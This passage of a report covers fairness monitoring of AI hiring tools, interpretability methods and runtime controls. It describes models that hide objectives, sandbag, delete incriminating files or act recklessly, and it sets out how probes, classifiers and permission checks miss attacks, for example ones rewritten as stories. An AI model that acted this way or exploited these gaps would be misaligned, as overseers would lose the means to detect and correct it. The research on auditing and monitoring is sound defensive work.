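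They also tested FairMon on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the US will reoffend. This time the monitor could compare true-positive rates, but only by checking whether each person reoffended within two years. Waiting for ground truth is a general problem in operational monitoring, and here a warning about unequal errors could arrive two years late.

A monitor that starts with few decisions will report large gaps by chance. Henzinger and colleagues therefore give an interval for the gap after each decision, and the interval narrows as decisions accumulate. A "pointwise" interval has, say, a 95 per cent chance of being right at any one moment, but an employer who checks every week is more likely to see a wrong one at some point. A "uniform" interval is wider and has a 95 per cent chance of being right at every moment, including all future ones, so it suits someone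 who watches continuously and plans to act on the first alarm. In simulations of bank loans and college admissions, each update took under a millisecond.

These monitors therefore need little computation, but their guarantees assume that the probabilities behind the decisions stay fixed. That assumption fails for a hiring tool when its vendor switches models or the mix of applicants changes. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of this research, explains more generally that a monitor can easily measure how fair a finite run of decisions has been, but can't estimate long-run fairness without assumptions about how the surroundings change.

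The overview also covers enforcement, in which software intervenes to keep a metric within a target range. This would make the monitor a runtime control. In the worked example, a ratio of 0.8 would require a selection rate of 30.4 per cent in group B, but that group's rate would be 28 per cent even if the tool found every qualified person. The control would therefore have to select more unqualified people from group B or reject more people from group A. Either way, it would decide individual cases by group membership, which discrimination law may forbid.

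Davis and colleagues provide the best evidence that fairness needs checking more than once. They trained models on 2013 records to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter on records from 2014 to 2023, covering 1,739,666 operations including the 2013 data. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients, and the gap between the groups grew. Updating the model made it more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap.

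As the pneumonia model aged, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened, while the gap in calibration (how well predicted risks match actual rates) narrowed. A hospital monitoring only one of these metrics would have missed the change in the other. After the researchers divided the records by quarter, they had too few patients to analyse any racial groups except Black and White patients.

### Models built for no particular use

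A developer that doesn't know how its model will be used tends to rely on general bias tests.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether standard bias tests predict bias in realistic tasks. They gave seven models three kinds of standard test about gender and occupation. In one, for example, the model must decide whether "he" in a sentence refers to the physician or the secretary. The same models then wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. The model that was least biased on the standard tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be least biased on the realistic tasks. Seven models is a small sample, but results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, which suggests that a more realistic general test would not have solved the problem either.

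Matched-CV tests are more informative for hiring, and they don't need ground truth. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. Each pair was matched to a real US job advert. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with human recruiters at large US firms had found a gap of 1.6 points.

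None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The study included only one model from 2023, which is too few to establish how that whole generation behaved. The results are still a good reason for a vendor to repeat its bias tests whenever the developer replaces the model, because even the direction of the bias may change.

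The result also depends on what the model has to produce. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, varying the candidate's gender (two) and racial or ethnic group (six) but keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five models, most of them fairly old, read each version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions. The job recommendations tilted only slightly towards management for men.

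Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they used identical wording on 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. A vendor that tested for bias only in who gets an interview could miss bias in the salaries its tool suggests.

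The bias that Karvonen and Marks found when they added an employer's own text to the prompt also depended on how the model had to answer. With a description of Meta in the prompt, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 per cent when they could answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but returned when they did so and were also told to accept only the top 10 per cent. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, so an employer would not have found the bias by reading it.

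Raman and colleagues conclude that developers should study how their training choices affect fairness later on and disclose whom they supply, while the companies that deploy the models should test them in the setting where they are used. Disclosure matters because, if many employers use tools built on the same model, the same people may be turned down everywhere, and each employer sees only its own rejections.

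### The privacy objection

Comparing groups of real applicants requires knowing who belongs to which group. Raman and colleagues warn that collecting or inferring this information can expose people such as noncitizens and queer people to more surveillance. Applicants might also reasonably fear that an employer will use records of their ethnicity or health against them.

A model may be able to infer an applicant's group even when the employer, or the person checking the model for bias, doesn't have that information. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from a college affiliation and became biased as a result. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions of a CV at least 98.5 per cent of the time when they saw the full profile. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) stresses that leaving such bias in place can do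 real harm to disabled people.

Testers can avoid collecting sensitive data by inventing applicants, as the matched-CV studies do, but this doesn't measure the selection rates of real applicants. Guessing applicants' groups from their CVs is unreliable for some groups. The same four models identified the Native American versions only 48 per cent of the time and the White versions 8 per cent, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. Raman and colleagues suggest collecting as few attributes as possible and keeping them in a separate process, away from the organisation's other data. This reduces the risk of misuse but still requires applicants to trust the organisation.

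EU data protection law has stricter rules for "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so comparing men with women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only the providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to process special-category data to find and correct bias. In the hiring example, that permission covered the vendor but not the employer.

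The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened it, on the grounds that deployers can cause bias too and that bias also arises in systems outside the high-risk category. A new Article 4a now covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job. The organisation must also:

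- protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and restrict who can see them;
- keep them from other parties;
- delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed them.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the change to have a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The law kept the strict necessity test and applied the old conditions to the organisations it newly covers. But many more organisations may now hold sensitive data, which creates more places where it could leak.

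Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. An employer can still choose not to calculate its selection rates by ethnic group, unless another law requires it.

The ban on sharing also makes it harder to get enough cases to measure bias. A small employer may have only a handful of applicants from a minority group. The obvious remedy is for the vendor to pool records from all its customers, but Article 4a, on its face, forbids employers to share the sensitive records they collect under it. They could perhaps send the vendor totals instead, though when only three people from a group have applied, even a total may reveal who was rejected.

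## Interpretability evidence and who has the access to produce it

Interpretability evidence comes from examining a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. An employer can learn from a selection-rate ratio that its hiring tool favours men, but not what inside the tool produces the difference.

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then recalculates that list at each layer before it produces the next token. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them, but a customer who uses the model through an API normally gets only the finished text.

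### Attribution for a single decision

Feature attribution divides the credit for one decision among the parts of the input. The simplest method is to delete a part and run the model again. In an invented example, the vendor's tool gives an applicant 71 points and shortlists anyone above 75. Without the line about a two-year career break, the same CV scores 78, so the applicant missed the shortlist because of that line.

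Testing a 40-line CV this way takes 41 runs. Someone with the model's weights can get an approximate answer faster from gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each input number changes. If *x* is the CV as a list of numbers, *x*′ is a neutral comparison and *f* is the score, then

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) ≈ Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ,

and each term in the sum is one input's share of the credit. The two sides are exactly equal if the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Language models are far more complicated than that, so the shares can be wrong.

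Deleting one line at a time can also mislead. Suppose the CV mentions Python twice, but one mention is enough for the tool to give the same score. Deleting either mention changes nothing, so the test attributes none of the score to either, although deleting both might lower it by 15 points. Checking every pair of lines would take another 780 runs.

An attribution can support a claim about only one case, such as that a tool would have shortlisted an applicant if their CV had not mentioned a career break. Testing whether the tool penalises career breaks in general requires a larger sample of CVs.

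Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use attribution to trace the steps between input and answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which might look like a cover-up to an outside observer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an answer, suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's.

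### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one kind of information in a model's activations. To build one that detects requests for help with hacking, a developer goes through five steps:

1. Collect requests that experts have labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations, *x*, at one or more layers.
3. Fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.)
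4. Use fresh examples to choose the value of *p* above which the probe raises an alarm.
5. Run the probe on new requests.

A probe scores each token in a request, so the developer must also decide how to combine the scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found large differences between methods when they hid attacks in very long prompts full of ordinary code. A probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it also flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. They eventually chose a probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of those averages. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

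Building a probe requires the model's activations and a set of labels. A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. For example, a hiring model's activations may well encode an applicant's sex, because the CV gives a first name, whether or not sex affects the score.

### Interventions

A researcher can test whether the model uses the information by changing it and watching the behaviour. One common method starts with two prompts that differ in a single respect, for example whether the model is undergoing a test or having a conversation. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's gives a direction. The researcher then adds or subtracts that direction while the model runs, which is known as steering. The resulting behaviour is compared with the model's normal behaviour and with the effect of a random change of the same size.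 Steering requires control over the model's calculation, so in practice the researcher needs the weights.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but put a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the edit back into activations and applied it at a single token. This made odd answers more common than a random change did. The result supports the claim that the model's internal record of the reward influenced its choice. Neither a probe nor the model's own text could have established that causal link.

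### The hidden-objective audit

Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective, and in 2025 four human teams investigated it. The researchers first trained the model on invented research documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor could notice the unwanted chocolate quite easily, but it was hard to discover why the model added it.

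According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this audit relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. In their own experiments, an automated auditor that searched the data for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately.

Questioning the model revealed much less. In the original experiment, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the biases when the model was made to write the user's next message instead of its own, and 11.4 per cent did when it was asked to complete a third-person description of the assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and trained it to withstand interrogation. Both rates fell to almost zero. The researchers found an internal feature that was active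 when the model exploited a bias, but they were unsure whether it would have led an audit team to the answer.

Newer tools may make the training data less important. Automated auditors using a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without that data, though they still needed the model's activations.

Internal access doesn't always give better results, however. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models named the behaviour within ten guesses in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent without reading activations, by having a second model write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed the internals helped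 with some models and not others, and steering towards "honesty" reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

Even the winning tool requires more access than a normal customer gets, because it bypasses the formatting that separates the user's turns from the model's. All these methods can also fail together. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified one of the five correctly using black-box methods and probes for deception, and two when they were allowed to fine-tune the models. Both scores are below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

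### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic has used interventions to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. It refused without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when the researchers suppressed a direction associated with being tested.

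Across these scenarios, suppressing such directions made misbehaviour more common in some cases, but never more common than in the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time. The results varied greatly between tests. In 50 research-sabotage scenarios, the unaltered model remarked on being tested every time and never misbehaved. With suppression, it misbehaved in one or a few of the 50, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. One extra failure means little in samples this small, since by the 3/*n* rule even zero failures in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 per cent. An earlier snapshot of the same model gave more cause for concern, because it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 once its test recognition was suppressed.

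Another possible explanation is that steering damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic addressed this in a separate set of automated audits by changing random features with the same strength. The strongest effects of suppressing test recognition were significantly larger than those of the random changes. The suppressed directions might also have carried some of the model's ethical inclinations, and the random changes can't rule that out. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompts used to find the directions did not mention good or bad behaviour.

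Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's recognition of tests made it modestly more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its test results suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a trick may be part of how it spots misuse anywhere, in which case the suppression removed a useful habit.

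Internal evidence can also show how much reading only the model's text would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They found them in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on ten evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. They also found signs in two of 50 real coding sessions, which gives a noise floor of about 4 per cent. The researchers counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign, so they advise using these figures only for comparisons.

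Later cards use internal analysis in similar ways. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user while its internals indicated that it registered them as transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses internal analyses as a check on the behavioural tests and presents them in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment.

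Readers have to take most interpretability evidence on trust. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) praises the card's candour but argues that it states some verdicts more confidently than its methods warrant, partly because the evaluators came mostly from the same model family as the model being tested. Outsiders can make that criticism from the published text, but they can't rerun the analysis without the weights.

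### Unfaithful and unstable explanations

An explanation of a model can be fluent but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders' explanations contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens. Anyone can check claims about the input by reading it, but an auditor wants to know what the model was "thinking", which nobody can look up.

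Explanations also vary with choices that should not matter. The same researchers trained models to answer questions about activations, and rewording a question could shift the models' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. In the hidden-objective model, autoencoders trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. Probes have a milder version of this problem. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points because individual results could vary substantially.

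An intervention can test an explanation. For example, if an activation is described as a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the description to "mouse" should change the poem. The poem changed about half the time, which is good evidence that the plan was real but doesn't do much to show that the description was complete.

Training data can provide an even better check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then suspected, and found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Only the developer could have made that check, so the party that produces the explanations is also best placed to validate them.

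### Probes as production classifiers

A probe built before a model's release can serve as a runtime control afterwards. The same classifier that a developer used to study harmful requests can screen live ones, and reading the activations takes very little extra compute because the model computes them anyway.

The Google DeepMind work informed the probes that now screen for cyber misuse in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model asked to judge each request.

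| | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. Sending only the doubtful cases, about 8 per cent, to Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The last row is the worrying one because a determined attacker will rewrite a request that fails.

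Anthropic's system, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has a similar design. A probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

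Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges for a second check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent, presumably with justification in some cases. It needed 3.5 per cent as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. Hired attackers made roughly 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one serious way through.

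A newer probe appears to be more accurate than a language model monitor and to cost less to run. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe at Reflection AI that caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in agents' work, against 72.7 per cent for a language model that read the text. They had set both to flag at most 5 per cent of a collection of difficult but harmless cases. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the monitored model's output by only 0.6 per cent. A language model supplied the labels, so the 93.1 per cent partly measures agreement with that model.

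These probes are part pre-deployment evaluation and part operational control, but the work stays with the developer. A probe has to run where the model's activations are computed, and a developer that changes the model has to check the probe again and probably retrain it.

### What an API customer can find out

A recruitment vendor that uses another company's model through an API can still do attribution by deletion, send matched CVs, and repeat requests to see how much the answers vary. The employer can do the same if the vendor lets it submit edited CVs, but it may see only a ranked list, and a line that lowers an applicant's score by seven points may not change the ranking.

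Either of them can ask the model to explain itself, which is cheap but unreliable, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments showed.

Without the activations, neither can build a probe, steer the model or check a claim in the developer's system card about the model's internals. The vendor could do all three if it switched to a model with public weights. It still might not get the training data, and it would learn little about its original model.

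An employer worried that a model penalises career breaks can delete any mention of the break from 200 CVs and count how many decisions change. If the employer suspects that the model recognises those CVs as a test and treats real applicants differently, it has to ask the developer.

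## What runtime controls measure

A company that can't see inside a model can put checks around it and keep a record of what they do. For example, a recruiter might ask the vendor's tool to read a new CV and email an interview invitation if the applicant looks suitable. The request passes through six points, each of which adds to the record.

| Point | What happens there | What the system records |
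|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A classifier checks the request and the CV, for example for hidden text | Score, flag or block, time taken |
| Model | The model reads the CV and drafts the email | Model version, response time |
| Output filter | Another classifier checks the draft, for example for a different applicant's details | Score, flag or block, time taken |
| Permission check | Software decides whether the model may send the email | Proposed action, decision, reason |
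| Log entry | The system joins these records under one request number | The whole sequence, with times |
| Human review | A person reads some of the flagged cases | Verdict, any override of the software |

Runtime controls may apply several checks at one point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that looks for topics in biology and cybersecurity and passes any match to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer midway while a second check tests whether it is harmful.

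Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the permission check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. File reads, searches and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a classifier check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own commentary, which might contain a persuasive justification. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

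Response times show whether a check came early enough to prevent harm. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, but the monitor runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, a monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes, which is soon enough to start an investigation but much too late to stop an agent from sending an email.

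Records can also have gaps. OpenAI doesn't run its misalignment monitor on Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for developers. On another interface, it can send alerts about some requests but can't link those requests into a sequence or pause the conversation. A customer who never gets an alert may be using an interface that the monitor doesn't cover.

Human decisions are weak evidence too. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, but many people may click without reading. Logged approvals and overrides therefore don't show that an action was safe or that the filter was wrong.

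### Why a block rate is not a risk rate

In an invented example, a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 of the 100 (a recall of 95 per cent) and wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless requests (a false-positive rate of 1 per cent).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

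Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests are harmful. If the filter blocks everything it flags, the block rate is about 1 per cent, and a manager who mistook this for the share of requests that are harmful would overestimate that share a hundredfold.

The block rate also barely changes when the risk changes. If the number of harmful requests doubled, blocks would rise from 10,094 to 10,188. If the filter's recall fell to 50 per cent, they would drop to 10,049. Chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 100, so the operator would probably not notice either change.

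In principle, the operator could subtract the false alarms. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *h* the share of requests that are harmful, the block rate is

*b* = *rh* + *f*(1 − *h*),

and therefore *h* = (*b* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

With the figures above, this gives the right answer, 100 harmful requests in a million. But the estimate rises to 206 if the operator believes that *f* is 0.99 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and falls below zero if the operator believes it is 1.01 per cent.

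Nobody is likely to know a filter's false-positive rate precisely, partly because it depends on what people ask. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's first filters trained on synthetic examples of what a written set of rules allows and forbids. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the questions in one chemistry test and 26.05 per cent in a harder one. A university chemistry department could therefore get far more false alarms than an average customer.

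Companies don't always distinguish the refusal rate from the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05 per cent refusal rate of Anthropic's newer filter as a share of all queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, and *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, repeats this. The mistake does little harm here, because wrongly refused queries can't outnumber all refused queries, so 0.05 per cent is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The figure gives no information about recall.

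### Measuring recall with seeded cases

In the invented example, the filter missed five harmful requests, leaving them among 989,906 unflagged requests. A reviewer who read a random 10,000 of the unflagged requests would find 0.05 harmful ones on average, so about 19 out of 20 such reviews would find none, even if the reviewer recognised every harmful request they read.

The practical way to measure recall is to send requests known to be harmful through the live control and count how many it stops. If a filter stops 950 of 1,000 such requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall is about 93.5 to 96.2 per cent. If one in 10,000 ordinary requests is harmful, someone would have to search about ten million of them to find 1,000 harmful ones.

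This requires the developer and the operator to cooperate. The developer has experts who can write and label harmful cases, while the operator knows which version of the control is running, what its threshold is and what it exempts. In the hiring example, the vendor could plant CVs with hidden text in an employer's queue, as long as it removed them before they pushed a real applicant off the shortlist.

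A test of the classifier alone can miss gaps in the system around it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous instructions for tasks such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. A language model, with human checks, judged that the permission system should have stopped 142 of the resulting actions, but 115 of them went ahead. The classifier checked 91 of the 142 and wrongly allowed 64. The other 51 never reached it, so improving the classifier would not have stopped them.

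Anthropic used seeded cases to compare its classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Testers rejected about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

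A company can also check a control against incidents that people have reported. OpenAI's internal monitor reportedly identified every incident that staff had raised. That is encouraging, but such a check can overstate how well a control works, because the incidents people notice may also be easier for software to catch. Anthropic's classifier blocked 96 per cent of the dangerous commands that testers had noticed (137 of 143), compared with 89 per cent of all dangerous commands.

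Like any test set, seeded cases cover only harms that somebody has thought of, and a developer can tune a control until it passes them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier and guarded against such tuning by sharing one set of synthetic attacks with Anthropic and withholding another. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

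### What recent tests found

A tester also needs harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, because a control that blocks everything has perfect recall. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command would delete or overwrite an important file. Each had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code behind it, so blocking a twin was always a mistake. They compared their own approval system, Caper, with six existing ones, under which harm occurred in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Systems that judged only the text blocked dangerous commands and their safe twins alike.

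| Control | Harm that got through | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | 4.4% of attempts to extract forbidden answers, against 86% without the filters | 0.38 percentage points more live queries refused |
| Newer version (Cunningham and colleagues) | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | At most about 0.05% of live queries |
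| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 17% of 52 real overreaching actions; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Claude Code auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | 81% of 142 actions | 19.8% of 111 actions |
| Caper (Wu and colleagues) | 7.8% of 102 dangerous tasks | 1.0% of 102 safe twins |

The two results for auto mode differ widely but don't contradict each other. Anthropic took its 52 cases from real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Ji and colleagues wrote ambiguous instructions, which make it especially hard to judge what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's figure is also imprecise, since 17 per cent of 52 cases has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. An operator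 therefore can't assume that either result will hold for its own users.

In auto mode's two-stage check, reducing false alarms also meant missing more overreaching actions. The quick first stage missed 6.6 per cent of overreaching actions and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of real traffic. The slower second stage cleared about 95 per cent of those false alarms, but it also released about 11 per cent of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. It received only flagged actions, so it could not catch any that the first stage had missed. *Exstill* points out that companies choose designs like this mainly to save time and computation, and that each saving involves a loss elsewhere.

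Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by 23.7 per cent, and Anthropic says the newer version adds about 1 per cent. The newer version also appears to cause fewer refusals, although Anthropic did not find the first system's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals statistically significant.

The evidence that the newer filters are harder to defeat is weaker. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on an earlier version, or one in every 53,000. At that rate, the attempts on the newest version would have found between three and four, but they found one. Even if the two versions were equally strong, those attempts would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

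Some tests measure the model and the control together. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to plant malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable, so the effect of its approval system was easier to see. The system reduced the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, stopping roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

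### What would have happened after a block

When a runtime control blocks an event, the operator never sees what harm the event would have caused. This is similar to what statisticians call censoring, where the final value of an observation is hidden. For example, if a medical study ends before a patient has recovered, the researchers never learn how long recovery took.

How much evidence remains depends on where the block occurred. If an input filter blocks a request, the operator has the request but no answer to it. If an output filter blocks an answer, a reviewer can read the answer but can't see what the user would have done with it. If a permission check blocks an action, the operator can see what was proposed but not what effects it would have had.

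In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use of Claude Code, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. The block prevented serious harm if the report contained trade secrets, but at most an embarrassment if it contained nothing sensitive. The log would contain one blocked action in either case.

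Caper recovers some of the missing evidence by running each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can undo any changes, before deciding whether to allow it. Running the command helps because the same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In one recorded case, a script for checking software dependencies read a credentials file and tried to contact three outside addresses. Caper blocked it and restored the earlier state. The sandbox had no internet connection, so the record shows the attempt but not what anyone would have done with the credentials.

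An operator can also run a control in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked without blocking it, as Anthropic did in a trial of its newer filters. The operator can then see what follows each flag, but any harm that no other control stops gets through.

One compromise is to let a random share of flagged cases through. If a recruitment vendor passes on 1 in 20 of the CVs its filter flags, it can multiply the number of good applicants among them by 20 to estimate how many the filter turns away. The worst likely outcome is a wasted interview. Letting through requests for help with chemical weapons would be too dangerous, so for the most serious harms the operator has to rely on seeded cases and expert judgment about the blocked requests.

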